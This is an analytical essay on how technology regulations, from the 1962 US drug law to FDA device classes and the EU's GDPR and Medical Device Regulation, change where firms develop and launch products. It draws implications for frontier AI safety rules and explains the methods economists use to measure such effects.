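# How technology regulation has changed where and how firms build products, and what that implies for frontier AI safety rules

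## What counts as moving, and how the effects of a rule are measured

Governments regulate technologies by requiring approval before sale, limiting the use of personal data, restricting exports or making firms test for particular dangers. A common objection is that firms will build the technology anyway in a country with looser rules, so the strict country loses the industry and gains little safety. Economists have tested versions of this claim on medicines, banks, stock exchanges and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The first measurements for rules on artificial intelligence date from 2026.

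Much of the current argument concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many people in countries that expect to receive the activity that regulation drives out of other countries see it as an opportunity. After the 2026 US midterm elections, commentators speculated that newly elected Democrats would restrict data centres and pass AI rules, and some technology optimists hoped that Britain would benefit. Dacombe (2026), in *America's AI backlash won't help Britain*, doubts that the restrictions will go that far. Amy Acton, who won the governor's race in Ohio, proposed that data centres cover all their own costs, offer only union jobs and build only on previously developed land. These conditions are tough but fall well short of a moratorium. Even a real crackdown would help Britain only if the activity it affected could move there, and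 people in this debate use "moving elsewhere" to describe several different events.

### What firms do in response to a rule

A firm that dislikes a new rule, or an investor who would have backed it, has more options than staying and leaving:

- Fewer entrants: new firms or products that would have appeared on the market never do.
- Exit: an existing firm or product leaves the market, often because its owner shuts it down.
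- Redesign: the firm keeps selling but changes the product, or the way it builds the product, to meet the rule.
- Market withdrawal: the firm does not sell in the jurisdiction, or sells there later than elsewhere, while development stays where it was.
- Relocation: the firm moves an activity to another jurisdiction. The activity may be research, production, computing, a stock market listing or the head office, and investors can move their capital without any firm moving at all.

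Only relocation matches the literal claim that development goes elsewhere, but it is easily confused with other outcomes because one number often covers several. For instance, the number of apps on sale in a country could fall because developers gave up, because foreign developers stopped serving that country, or because fewer start-ups were founded. There are also different kinds of relocation, since a company can change its legal seat or rent computing abroad without moving its engineers or researchers.

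For safety rules, withholding a model from one country is very different from moving the laboratory. A developer that withholds a model may still train it in the same building, with the same staff and precautions. If the developer moves the laboratory, the government of the country it left may lose its power to inspect the work.

### Sale-based and site-based rules

Which of these responses makes sense for a firm depends heavily on what triggers the rule. A sale-based rule binds anyone who sells or offers a product in a territory, wherever it was made. A site-based rule applies to an activity because it takes place in the territory.

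Suppose a firm earns 30 a year in the regulated territory and 60 a year elsewhere. Compliance costs 10 a year, and moving development abroad costs a one-time 40.

Under a sale-based rule, a firm that stays and complies keeps 30 + 60 − 10 = 80 a year. If it moves its development abroad but keeps selling in the territory, it must still comply, so it keeps the same 80 a year and has spent 40 on the move. If it withdraws from the market, it keeps 60, so the firm stays and complies. If compliance cost more than 30 a year, the firm would withdraw, but it would still have no reason to move.

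If the same 10 a year instead falls on development work done inside the territory, the firm can move, sell to its old customers from abroad and keep the full 90. The extra 10 a year pays for the move in four years. Over ten years the firm earns 860 by moving and 800 by staying. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, the move takes a little over five years to pay for itself, which is still worthwhile for a firm with a long horizon.

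This result is easily reversed, however. If the best engineers refuse to move and their absence costs the firm 10 a year, the gain disappears. If the new host country adopts the same rule after two years, the firm has saved 20 and spent 40. The calculation also assumes that the firm can still sell in the territory from outside. A government can prevent this by adding a sale-based rule to the site-based one, and many laws combine the two. The GDPR covers firms in the EU and foreign firms that target EU residents. In an example from Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, it applies to a Canadian online shop that offers shipping to EU customers. Acton's conditions for data centres, by contrast, are site-based, so they would apply to construction in Ohio but not to a data centre in Britain.

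The effects of California's carbon market, a site-based rule, have been measured. From 2013 the state required power stations and industrial plants emitting at least 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year to hold a tradable allowance for each ton. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, followed 2,806 plants of 511 listed US companies from 2010 to 2015. Companies with poor access to outside finance cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to plants in other states, but raised emissions at their plants elsewhere in the US by 29% relative to plants whose owners had no presence in California. Their total emissions rose by as much as 21%. Companies with easy access to finance showed neither change.

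All the companies faced the same rule, but only some moved production. Bartram and colleagues attribute the difference to the cost of capital. A company that can borrow cheaply runs every profitable plant, even if its California plant is slightly less profitable than the others. A company short of funds has to choose among its plants, and a modest new cost changes their ranking. The companies that shifted output also tended to have similar plants with spare capacity in other states, which kept the cost of moving low. Because companies short of funds differ from others in many ways, the researchers measured financial strain at least three years before the rule took effect, to make sure that the rule had not caused it. The finding concerns output shifted between existing factories. A research laboratory without a similar site and spare capacity elsewhere would cost much more to move.

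### The Brussels effect

A firm that stays in a market with a sale-based rule also chooses whether to sell one version of its product or two. The Brussels effect occurs when firms apply EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two. The name comes from Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012), a law review article on how EU standards spread abroad. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* explains that the rules spread this way through markets, rather than through political agreement or the threat of sanctions.

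In the invented example, suppose the compliant version is a little less attractive and loses the firm 3 a year in sales outside the territory, while maintaining a second version would cost 5 a year. The firm keeps 77 with one version and 75 with two, so it sells the compliant version everywhere. If the two costs were reversed, it would sell a separate version outside the territory.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions in more detail. The EU rule must be stricter than other countries' rules on at least some dimension. The market must be large enough to keep firms in it, and customers must not abandon the product when its price rises or its quality falls. Regulators need the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to punish breaches. The firms must sell internationally, and making two versions of the product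 must cost more than making one. That is most likely where compliance requires "early forking", a change to a basic feature early in development that leaves the firm maintaining two technical systems. When firms respond directly by applying the EU rule abroad, Siegmann and Anderljung call it the de facto effect. They use "de jure" for foreign governments that copy EU law.

### Difference-in-differences

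To find out which of these things happened, a researcher has to know what firms would have done without the rule. Governments do not impose regulations at random, so economists look for comparisons that come close to experiments. The most popular method of this kind is arguably difference-in-differences (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, 2026), which subtracts the before-and-after change in an unregulated control group from the change in a regulated group.

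Suppose that 100 firms a year entered the market in a regulated territory before a rule and 60 a year afterwards. In an unregulated territory, entry fell from 100 to 90 over the same years. The regulated territory lost 40 entrants a year, but the unregulated territory lost 10 with no rule at all, so the estimated effect of the rule is

(60 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −30.

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that entry in the two territories would have changed by the same amount without the rule. No data can prove this, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the regulated territory without the rule. If a recession confined to that territory would have cut entry to 75 even without the rule, then the rule caused a fall of 15, half the estimate.

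The method also requires that the rule leave the control group alone, and technology rules often break this condition. Firms abroad may adopt the rule through the Brussels effect, or may lose a market that they had counted on. Activity may also leave the regulated territory and turn up in the very place that serves as the control. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows what happens to the estimate. Any effect on the control group enters with its sign reversed:

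estimate = effect on the regulated group − effect on the control group.

Very different histories can therefore produce the same figures, 60 entrants in one territory and 90 in the other. In each row of this table, the parallel-trends assumption holds and the estimate is −30.

| Effect of the rule outside the territory | Entry in each territory without the rule | Effect in the regulated territory | Effect in the control territory | Effect on both together |
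|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| It deters some entrants there too | 95 | −35 | −5 | −40 |
| Some entrants move there | 80 | −20 | +10 | −10 |

When the rule also discourages firms in the control territory, the estimate understates the damage. When some entrants shift to the control territory, the estimate overstates it. In the last row, 10 of the 20 lost entrants reappear, so the estimate of −30 overstates the regulated territory's loss by half and is three times the two territories' combined loss. Leakage is economists' term for the share of a regulated activity that reappears with firms or places outside the rule, and here it is one half. Readers of a study that reports only the −30 cannot tell whether the rule suppressed new firms or moved some of them, which they need to know to judge the claim that development goes elsewhere.

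Butts illustrates the danger with a dispute over US Empowerment Zones, which gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. Researchers who compared the zones with neighbourhoods whose applications had failed, most of them far away, found significant reductions in poverty. Others compared the zones with neighbourhoods within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no statistically significant effect. Both results make sense if the benefits spilled over the boundary, because the nearby neighbourhoods would have improved too.

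A researcher can guard against this by separating out the control units close enough for the rule to affect them and relying on the rest. The California study did something similar in its second comparison, which used companies with no Californian production to shift as the benchmark for plants in other states. For software, a firm's share of sales in the regulated territory may be a better measure of closeness than physical distance. But the method needs a group that the rule does not affect, and Johnson considers such a group unusually hard to find for a law as broad as the GDPR.

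When territories adopt a rule in different years, the standard regression partly compares late adopters with places already under the rule. In principle, it can then produce a negative estimate even if every true effect is positive. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, checked how often this matters by re-estimating 1,430 results from 116 economics papers with two newer methods. The sign changed in 14.9% of comparisons with one method and 12.0% with the other, but much of that was statistical noise. Hull estimates a 0.7% to 2.4% chance that the standard regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign. This is somewhat reassuring about older studies, but the exercise does not account for failures of parallel trends, and a better estimation method cannot correct for a control group that the rule has itself affected.

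The measured effect of a rule also depends on enforcement. Johnson warns against assuming that firms obey a regulation as written, since compliance varies by industry, country and firm size. A small estimated effect may mean that the rule was cheap to follow or that hardly any firms followed it.

### Event studies and thresholds

An event study estimates the gap between regulated and unregulated groups separately for each period before and after a rule starts. If the gap was steady before the rule, the parallel-trends assumption looks more credible, and the later estimates show whether the effect grows or fades. The design needs a clear starting date, which is hard to choose when firms begin to comply between a law's passage and its enforcement.

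Regression discontinuity compares plants or firms just above a legal threshold with those just below it, on the assumption that they are otherwise alike. California's carbon rule, for example, covered a plant that emitted 26,000 tons a year and exempted one that emitted 24,000. Such a comparison applies only to plants near the threshold, and it fails if owners can choose which side they are on.

Bunching analysis estimates how many firms act to stay below a rule's threshold. If a rule exempts plants that emit less than 25,000 tons, and unusually many plants report emissions just under that level, the surplus over a smooth distribution gives an estimate of how many owners held back production, cleaned up or adjusted their reports to stay exempt.

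### Why threats to leave are weak evidence

Firms announce what they will do long before any of these methods can produce a result, as AI companies have done since 2023. These announcements deserve little weight as forecasts. The invented firm under the sale-based rule will stay, because withdrawal would cut its income from 80 to 60. It still has a reason to threaten withdrawal: a legislature that believes the threat may drop the rule, which would save the firm 10 a year, and if the threat failed the firm would lose only some credibility. A firm that really would withdraw has the same reason to say so, so the threat does little to distinguish the two.

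Legislatures also respond to threats to leave, and if they soften the bill, nobody learns what the firm would have done under the original text. The word "leave" is usually vague. A company may mean that it will stop selling a product, which it can do and undo within days, while its audience thinks it will close a laboratory.

A company's warning about a rule can still come partly true. Bartram and colleagues describe a large petroleum company that campaigned against California's carbon rule with placards at its petrol pumps, predicting lost jobs and harm to consumers. In the three years after the rule took effect, the company kept refining in California but cut emissions at one of its largest refineries there by 8%, while raising them by more than 10% at some of its largest refineries in other states, including Louisiana and Texas. The size and direction of this shift are known from plant-level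 emissions reports. They could not have been inferred from the placards, because companies with easy access to finance, which shifted nothing, could have put up the same ones.

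## Drug approval and the fall in new medicines, 1962 to 1986

Until 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new medicine in the United States had to show only that it was safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sixty days to object, and if it did not, the drug could go on sale.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 ended this automatic approval and required proof of efficacy, meaning scientific evidence that a drug works. Before giving a new compound to people, a company now had to send the FDA its animal test results and a plan for the human trials, which the agency could stop. The FDA also gained power over advertising claims. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) uses admittedly crude data to estimate that approval took an average of seven months before the law and 27 months from 1967.

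Congress passed the law because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it, nearly all of them in Europe. Critics had attacked drug prices and advertising in congressional hearings for years, but Wardell and Lasagna (1975), in *Regulation and Drug Development*, think Congress would almost certainly not have legislated without the disaster. The FDA had never approved thalidomide for sale, and Wardell and Lasagna argue that the new requirements would not have prevented a similar tragedy. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so an efficacy test would not have kept it off the market.

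Far fewer new medicines appeared after the law. *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (Grabowski, 1976) reports that the FDA approved an average of 56 new chemical entities (compounds never marketed before) a year from 1950 to 1961 and 17 a year from 1962 to 1975. It is hard to establish how much of that fall the law caused, because thalidomide frightened doctors, companies and regulators at the same time as it led to the law.

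### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect in 1973. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a larger market. He fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that related the number of new chemical entities each year to earlier prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of new drugs already launched. He then applied the equation to figures for later years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and treated the difference between the predicted and actual numbers as the law's effect.

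Peltzman counted 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. His equation predicted no fall, so he attributed the entire difference, about 26 drugs a year, to the 1962 law.

He valued the loss by estimating consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a drug and what they did pay. According to Grabowski's summary of the results, consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never arrived, and another $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition and cost more. But they saved less than $100 million a year by not buying drugs that did not work. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year, about 6% of all drug sales.

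James Jondrow had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in a doctoral dissertation, estimating that the law's benefits to consumers were 2.24 times its costs. Both men found similar rates of ineffective drug use before 1962. They disagreed mainly because Jondrow did not count the loss from effective drugs that never appeared, which was the largest loss in Peltzman's estimate.

Any judgment of the law therefore depends on whether it caused the shortfall and on what the missing drugs were worth. Peltzman's method is weak on the first point. His equation contains no direct measure of scientific opportunity, so if researchers had used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s, it would attribute the resulting fall to the law. It would do the same with a fall caused by new caution among doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that even "if the entire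 FDA staff had gone fishing", thalidomide would have cut the number of adventurous drugs under study.

The timing gives the critics some support, because approvals were already falling before the law passed in late 1962. They went from 76 in 1959 to 55 in 1960, 43 in 1961 and 30 in 1962. But 1959 was the highest year of the period, and approvals had been as low as 45 in 1958, so part of the early fall was a return from a peak. After the law passed, approvals stayed well below their earlier range, at no more than 25 a year from 1963 to 1975, compared with at least 40 a year from 1950 to 1961.

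The FDA maintained that the missing drugs mostly had little medical value, but Peltzman had found little sign of this. Expert ratings suggested that at most about 10% of new drugs before 1962 were ineffective, and the proportion was much the same afterwards. The average new drug also accounted for about 0.1% of all prescriptions in both periods. If the law had screened out only trivial products, that average should have risen.

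Sales are an imperfect guide to medical value, however, and the FDA's own lists of important new drugs suggest a smaller decline. The agency produced four such lists between 1971 and 1974, which Grabowski reprints. They differ widely. For 1959, one contains 21 drugs and another contains four. Yet on every list the annual average fell by only 15% to 29% between 1950–61 and 1962–70, while total approvals fell by two-thirds. The FDA had an obvious interest in the result and did not explain its criteria, and most academic rankings show a significant decline in important drugs. Even so, the lists are a reason to doubt Peltzman's assumption that the missing drugs were as valuable on average as the ones that arrived.

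### Britain as a control group

The FDA also pointed out that new drugs had become rarer in England, France and West Germany, where the American law did not apply. Science may have slowed everywhere, or the American law may have reduced the supply of drugs to other countries, since US companies accounted for 38% to 47% of British prescription drug sales from 1962 to 1974.

Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing the United States with Britain. Britain introduced safety reviews before sale in 1963, but it did not require formal proof of efficacy until its Medicines Act took effect in 1971. The researchers counted only the drugs that each country's own laboratories had discovered and brought to market there, because many drugs sold in Britain came from American laboratories. They then divided each count by what the industry had spent on research about five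 years earlier.

| Period | US: new drugs per $1 million of research | Britain: new drugs per $1 million of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

(Research spending is in constant 1963 dollars.)

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the 1962 law, then the law cut it by about half. Regressions gave similar results, estimating that the law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total rise in cost.

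Some of the apparent loss might have been delay, because a drug that takes longer to develop enters the count later. Grabowski and colleagues checked this by allowing average US development time to grow from 2.5 to 8 years. The estimated effect fell only from 2.36 to 2.16.

They also chose their assumptions so that errors would tend to understate the law's effect. British companies developed drugs with the American market in mind, so the American law probably raised their costs too, and Britain's own safety reviews may have done the same. They counted both effects as part of the worldwide slowdown. But figures for Britain, the control group, were available for only two years before the law, too few to show whether trends in the two countries had been parallel. The researchers also had to use a fitted trend to fill gaps in the data on British research spending after 1966.

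Britain's experience provides better support. Between 1966–70 and 1970–74, as proof of efficacy became compulsory there, productivity fell by 58% in Britain and 26% in the United States. The gap-filled spending figures affect this comparison too, but it would be an unlikely coincidence for each country to run short of ideas just as it adopted the same kind of rule.

The law thus probably had a large effect, but a smaller one than Peltzman estimated, and his welfare estimate is sensitive to the difference. If the law caused half of the shortfall, and the losses from missing drugs and higher prices were also half as large, consumers would lose $175 million to $225 million a year. Subtracting a saving of up to $100 million on useless drugs could reduce the net loss to as little as $75 million. If the missing drugs were also less valuable than average, the savings might have roughly offset the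 losses.

### Why small companies lost more

The average cost of a new drug hides large differences between companies. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, again used British productivity trends as the control but separated American companies by the size of their research budgets. Smaller companies suffered "devastating" falls in research productivity. The largest suffered only moderate falls and apparently benefited overall, because they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost from lower research productivity.

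The tests needed to prove efficacy cost a small company about as much as a large one. A large company can spread the expense over more sales and can afford several failures if it has many drugs in development, while a company with one or two candidates may not survive its first failure. The risk of failure had also risen. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market; by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did.

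Grabowski reports that the number of American companies launching at least one new chemical entity fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71. The four largest companies' share of new-drug sales rose from 24% to 49%, although their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26%. In Britain the equivalent share of new-drug sales fell from 40% in 1962–66 to 15% in 1967–71, which seems to point to the American law as the cause of the difference.

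Britain is a poor control group here, though. American companies' share of new-drug sales in Britain dropped from 54% to 15% over roughly the same years, which accounts for much of the fall in concentration. Grabowski suspects that the American law caused this drop. US companies usually launched at home first, so when the FDA approved fewer drugs, they had fewer to bring to Britain. Thomas's comparison of American companies with one another is better evidence on company size than comparing the two national markets.

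### The drug lag

Patients could also lose out when a drug reached the American market late. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, called this delay the "drug lag". The lag is an example of market withdrawal rather than relocation.

In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), Wardell compared which drugs each country introduced from 1962 to 1971, and when, in nine areas of medicine. Wardell and Lasagna report that 82 of 180 new drugs reached both countries by the end of 1971. Britain had 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States had 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 arrived in the same year. Another 77 drugs were on sale only in Britain and 21 only in the United States.

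The size of the lag depends on which of these numbers one uses. Among drugs that reached both countries, Britain's average lead was only about nine months after subtracting the American leads from the British ones. The larger difference was in drugs that America did not have at all, but some of those had little value, and a few were dangerous. Guanoxan, a treatment for high blood pressure available only in Britain, often damaged the liver, and British doctors hardly used it.

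Some FDA delays mattered. Beta-blockers had become a standard British treatment for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, but the FDA did not approve one for that purpose until 1973. Wardell and Lasagna also argue that earlier approval of safer sleeping pills would have prevented many fatal overdoses in the United States. But any comparison of the two systems should also include the sharp rise in British asthma deaths in the 1960s. One suspected cause was a high-strength inhaler sold there, though Wardell and Lasagna blame poor monitoring after sale rather than lax approval.

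These counts cannot isolate the effect of the 1962 law because they begin that year and so don't show whether America already lagged. Later updates suggest that much of the lag came from how the FDA worked rather than from the requirement to prove efficacy. Britain adopted that requirement in 1971, yet *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found the United States still 1.9 years behind, with no improvement between the first and second halves of the period's last ten years. The gap in exclusive drugs had narrowed, with 70 available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. Sir Derrick Dunlop, who had led Britain's drug safety committee, thought that British reviewers were less cautious because they were outside experts whose careers did not depend on their decisions. FDA officials faced hostile hearings in Congress if they approved a bad drug but not if they rejected a good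 one. The agency began to review drugs much faster only after 1992.

### Did factories, trials and research move abroad?

A company could not avoid proving efficacy by moving abroad, because approval was a sale-based rule. A drug from a Swiss laboratory needed the same evidence as one from New Jersey to be sold in the United States. But two other parts of US law were site-based. The FDA controlled human trials conducted in the United States, and companies could not export a drug from the country before the FDA approved it, except to experts for research. A factory in Britain could therefore supply British patients with a drug that was legal there but still awaiting US approval, while an American factory could not. The export ban had mattered less when FDA approval took seven months.

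The evidence that factories moved is weak. Grabowski concluded that regulation had "apparently" sped up investment in foreign plants, but he gave no count of the plants or their jobs. Like companies in other industries, American drug companies had begun to replace exports with foreign production before 1962, partly because of tariffs and taxes. Congress relaxed the export ban in the Drug Export Amendments Act of 1986. If the ban had been a main reason to build abroad, fewer companies should have done so afterwards, but Grabowski's evidence ends a decade too early to show whether that happened.

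First launches quickly shifted abroad. In 1961 and 1962, American companies and institutions discovered 51 drugs that went on sale somewhere in the world, and 38 drugs from all sources were launched first in the United States. From 1963 to 1973, the figures were 196 and 54. Even if all 54 were American discoveries, nearly three-quarters of American discoveries went on sale first in another country. These figures cover only where companies first sold their drugs, not where they discovered or made them.

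Lasagna and Wardell surveyed the fifteen largest US drug companies about where they first tested new compounds in people. Before 1966, the companies tested almost none abroad first. By 1974, they tested half abroad first. All fifteen companies replied, and they did about 80% of the industry's research, so there is little doubt that early human trials moved abroad.

It is less clear that the law caused companies to move trials abroad. The survey had no control group, such as European companies free to choose between the same countries, and the shift began about four years after the law. The FDA also distrusted foreign data, so companies had to repeat their trials in the United States, which gave them a reason to stay. Grabowski suggests that moving could still pay, because a company could try many compounds abroad, where early trials were cheaper, and bring only the successful ones home for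 the tests that the FDA required. But even without the law, companies had reason to run trials in the countries where their sales were growing fastest, to win over local doctors and officials.

Research spending moved abroad much less. American drug companies spent 5% of their research budgets abroad in 1961, 8% in 1971 and 15% in 1974, twelve years after the law. Most of the increase came in the last three years, when a weaker dollar also inflated the dollar value of foreign spending. Adjusted for general inflation, research spending inside the United States roughly doubled between 1961 and 1974. It grew slowly after 1971, and Grabowski thinks it may have shrunk if research costs rose faster than other prices.

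## Faster drug review, medical devices and trials abroad, 1992 to 2026

The FDA reviewed drugs faster after Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies pay the agency fees, and in return it commits to deadlines for reviewing their applications. By 2008 the FDA was promising a decision on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, and fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The Act kept the 1962 requirement that companies prove efficacy, so it gives some idea of the harm done by delay, separately from the burden of producing evidence.

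In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) proposed a method for weighing speed against safety and applied it to the user-fee laws. In an earlier summary, *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun (2007) put the gain to patients and companies from faster review at $18 billion to $31 billion, and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even with the smallest gain and the highest safety cost, the net benefit is $1.4 billion. The calculation values earlier access by what buyers pay for drugs, which is an uncertain guide to health when insurers pay and doctors choose. It also covers all drugs together, so the net benefit could be positive even if the FDA had rushed to approve some drugs that it should have refused.

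### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A reviewer who still has doubts as the deadline approaches may approve a drug that the agency would have rejected or labeled differently with more time. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, looked for such approvals with Zucker and Avorn in a study published in March 2008. They found that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label.

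The FDA replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records were missing others. KFF Health News reports corrected rates of 15% for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for 226 others. Those rates represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases change them noticeably.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered clear errors in the data and added factors that the earlier analysis had omitted. In their regressions, the link between approval near a deadline and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had been involved in the dispute before, as Nardinelli, an FDA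 economist, had written to the journal about the 2008 study.

Evidence from other countries suggests that rushing is a real problem but the Act is not its only cause. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea approved 18.6% of their drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. The researchers know of no agency formally judged on its output at the end of the year. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported adverse effects, including deaths, even after the researchers adjusted for the disease treated and the year. Companies did not seem to time their applications to benefit from the surges.

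Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, and the researchers could check for this only with American data on use. They also could not measure how much patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. Hurrying might do some good if a regulator is normally too cautious. On present evidence, the Act probably brought a net benefit, but it is still unclear whether its deadlines made drugs less safe.

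### How approval rules shaped medical devices

Medical devices offer more varied evidence than drugs because the FDA sorts them into three classes with very different requirements. The maker of a Class I device, the lowest-risk kind, generally only has to register its factory. A Class II device usually has to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and full approval before sale. In an industry survey of 204 mostly young companies, getting a device through the FDA cost an average of $24 million by the Class II route and $75 million by the Class III route.

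Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device spent 34% longer in review than the companies that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found the reverse, with pioneers at an advantage.

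Approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was. Stern attributes much of the delay to uncertainty about what the regulator would require, and suggests that the FDA could reduce it by publishing guidance promptly. According to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, the delay makes smaller developers less likely to go first. A demanding rule with clear tests may therefore discourage fewer pioneers than a milder one whose tests are not yet written.

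Coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of stricter testing. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies certified that a stent was safe. The FDA also required proof that it was effective, which often meant a large randomised trial. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2018) tracked stent prices and use in American and European hospitals from 2004 to 2013. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

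Stents that never entered the US made up 81% of the stent products on sale in the EU but only 23% of the stents doctors implanted there. Doctors also knew less about them, because companies had published a clinical trial for 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA approved. The trials of approved stents also had 4.7 times as many patients.

To find out whether the extra trials were useful, Grennan and Town compared stents already on sale in Europe that were undergoing American trials with stents that were not. The stents in American trials were better on average from the start, but doctors were about equally uncertain about both groups. Over time, European use of the stents in American trials became steadier and rose, while use of the others did neither. The most likely explanation is that European doctors were learning from trials that companies ran to satisfy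 the FDA.

Grennan and Town estimate that the EU would have raised total surplus by 3% to 7% if it had required stent trials to run at least 16 to 17 months longer. The US standard was statistically indistinguishable from the best one in their model. They also estimate that European welfare would have fallen by 6.4% if the US had lowered its testing to the EU level. This complicates any comparison between the two markets, because the EU, with its lighter regulation, was benefiting from the US rule. However, the results concern only proof of effectiveness for one mature product, and they do not cover stents that companies never tried to develop because they expected the tests to be too expensive.

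*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) gets closer to that missing group by studying device types that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class. The FDA moved 12 types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and a larger set of simpler devices, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. Rogers used difference-in-differences to compare each with similar types whose class did not change.

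| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | At least 140% more | 62% more, but not significant with the preferred control group |
| New companies entering | 600% more | 72% more |
| Serious adverse events | Small rise, not significant | Significant fall |

The 600% increase started from a low base. The number of new companies per device type rose from one every ten years to about seven. Submissions to the FDA jumped at once, and Rogers thinks some were for devices already on sale in Europe. The gradual rise in patents over several years is better evidence of new research. The largest increases came from smaller companies with little experience of regulation, the same kind of company that lost most from the 1962 drug law.

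Surprisingly, injuries fell after the FDA removed a safety review. Rogers attributes much of this to lawsuits. A company whose Class II device had passed the FDA's review could use that as a defence in court, but lost the defence when the device moved to Class I. Safety improved mostly at large companies, which have more to lose in court than a small company that can go bankrupt. Rogers found no detectable change in safety when the FDA deregulated another group of devices after the defence had disappeared.

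In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler critiques an earlier version of Rogers' paper and raises a serious problem with its safety figures. The FDA's database began including reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, and many devices moved to Class I during the same decade. Similar trends before reclassification mean little if the database was then recording only a fraction of injuries. Rogers' 2025 version also measures serious events as a share of all reports, which should reduce the problem, and reaches the same conclusion. Fiedler accepts that a device's class can strongly affect patents and entry, but doubts that the Class III results apply to other devices in that class, because the FDA chose to reclassify the ones it considered least risky.

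### Did the EU's device regulation send launches to America?

Europe was once the usual place to launch a new device. PlasticsToday's *Gone Are the Days of Europe-First Medical Device Innovation* describes a study by researchers at Harvard and King's College London of 309 prominent devices approved in both the EU and the US. The EU had approved 63% of them first, and those devices were three times as likely as the rest to need safety alerts or recalls.

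The EU then raised its requirements. Its Medical Device Regulation, passed in 2017, took effect in May 2021, and a companion regulation for diagnostic tests followed a year later. Both apply depending on where a product is sold, so a company could delay or avoid complying only by selling elsewhere first and bringing the product to Europe later or not at all.

Manufacturers say they are doing this. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, found in its *Survey Report analysing the availability of Medical Devices in 2022* (2022) that about half of respondents had stopped, or planned to stop, treating the EU as their first choice for approval. MedTech Europe (2025) found that fewer companies were launching first in Europe than under the old rules. According to Citeline's *Study: How Cost And Timeline Uncertainty Plague Medtech In The EU*, the number choosing the EU first fell by 33%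 among large device makers and 19% among small and medium-sized ones. Among makers of diagnostic tests, it fell by 40% for large companies and 12% for small and medium-sized ones.

These companies want lighter rules and know that the Commission reads the surveys. Some of the 2022 answers also described plans rather than actions. But RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that in a survey for a study the EU itself commissioned, 57% of respondents had cut their range of devices and 24% had stopped producing devices for the EU market because of the two regulations. None of the surveys has a control group, so they can't show how many launches would have shifted anyway, but it would be odd if doubling the cost of certification for some companies had no effect on where they launched.

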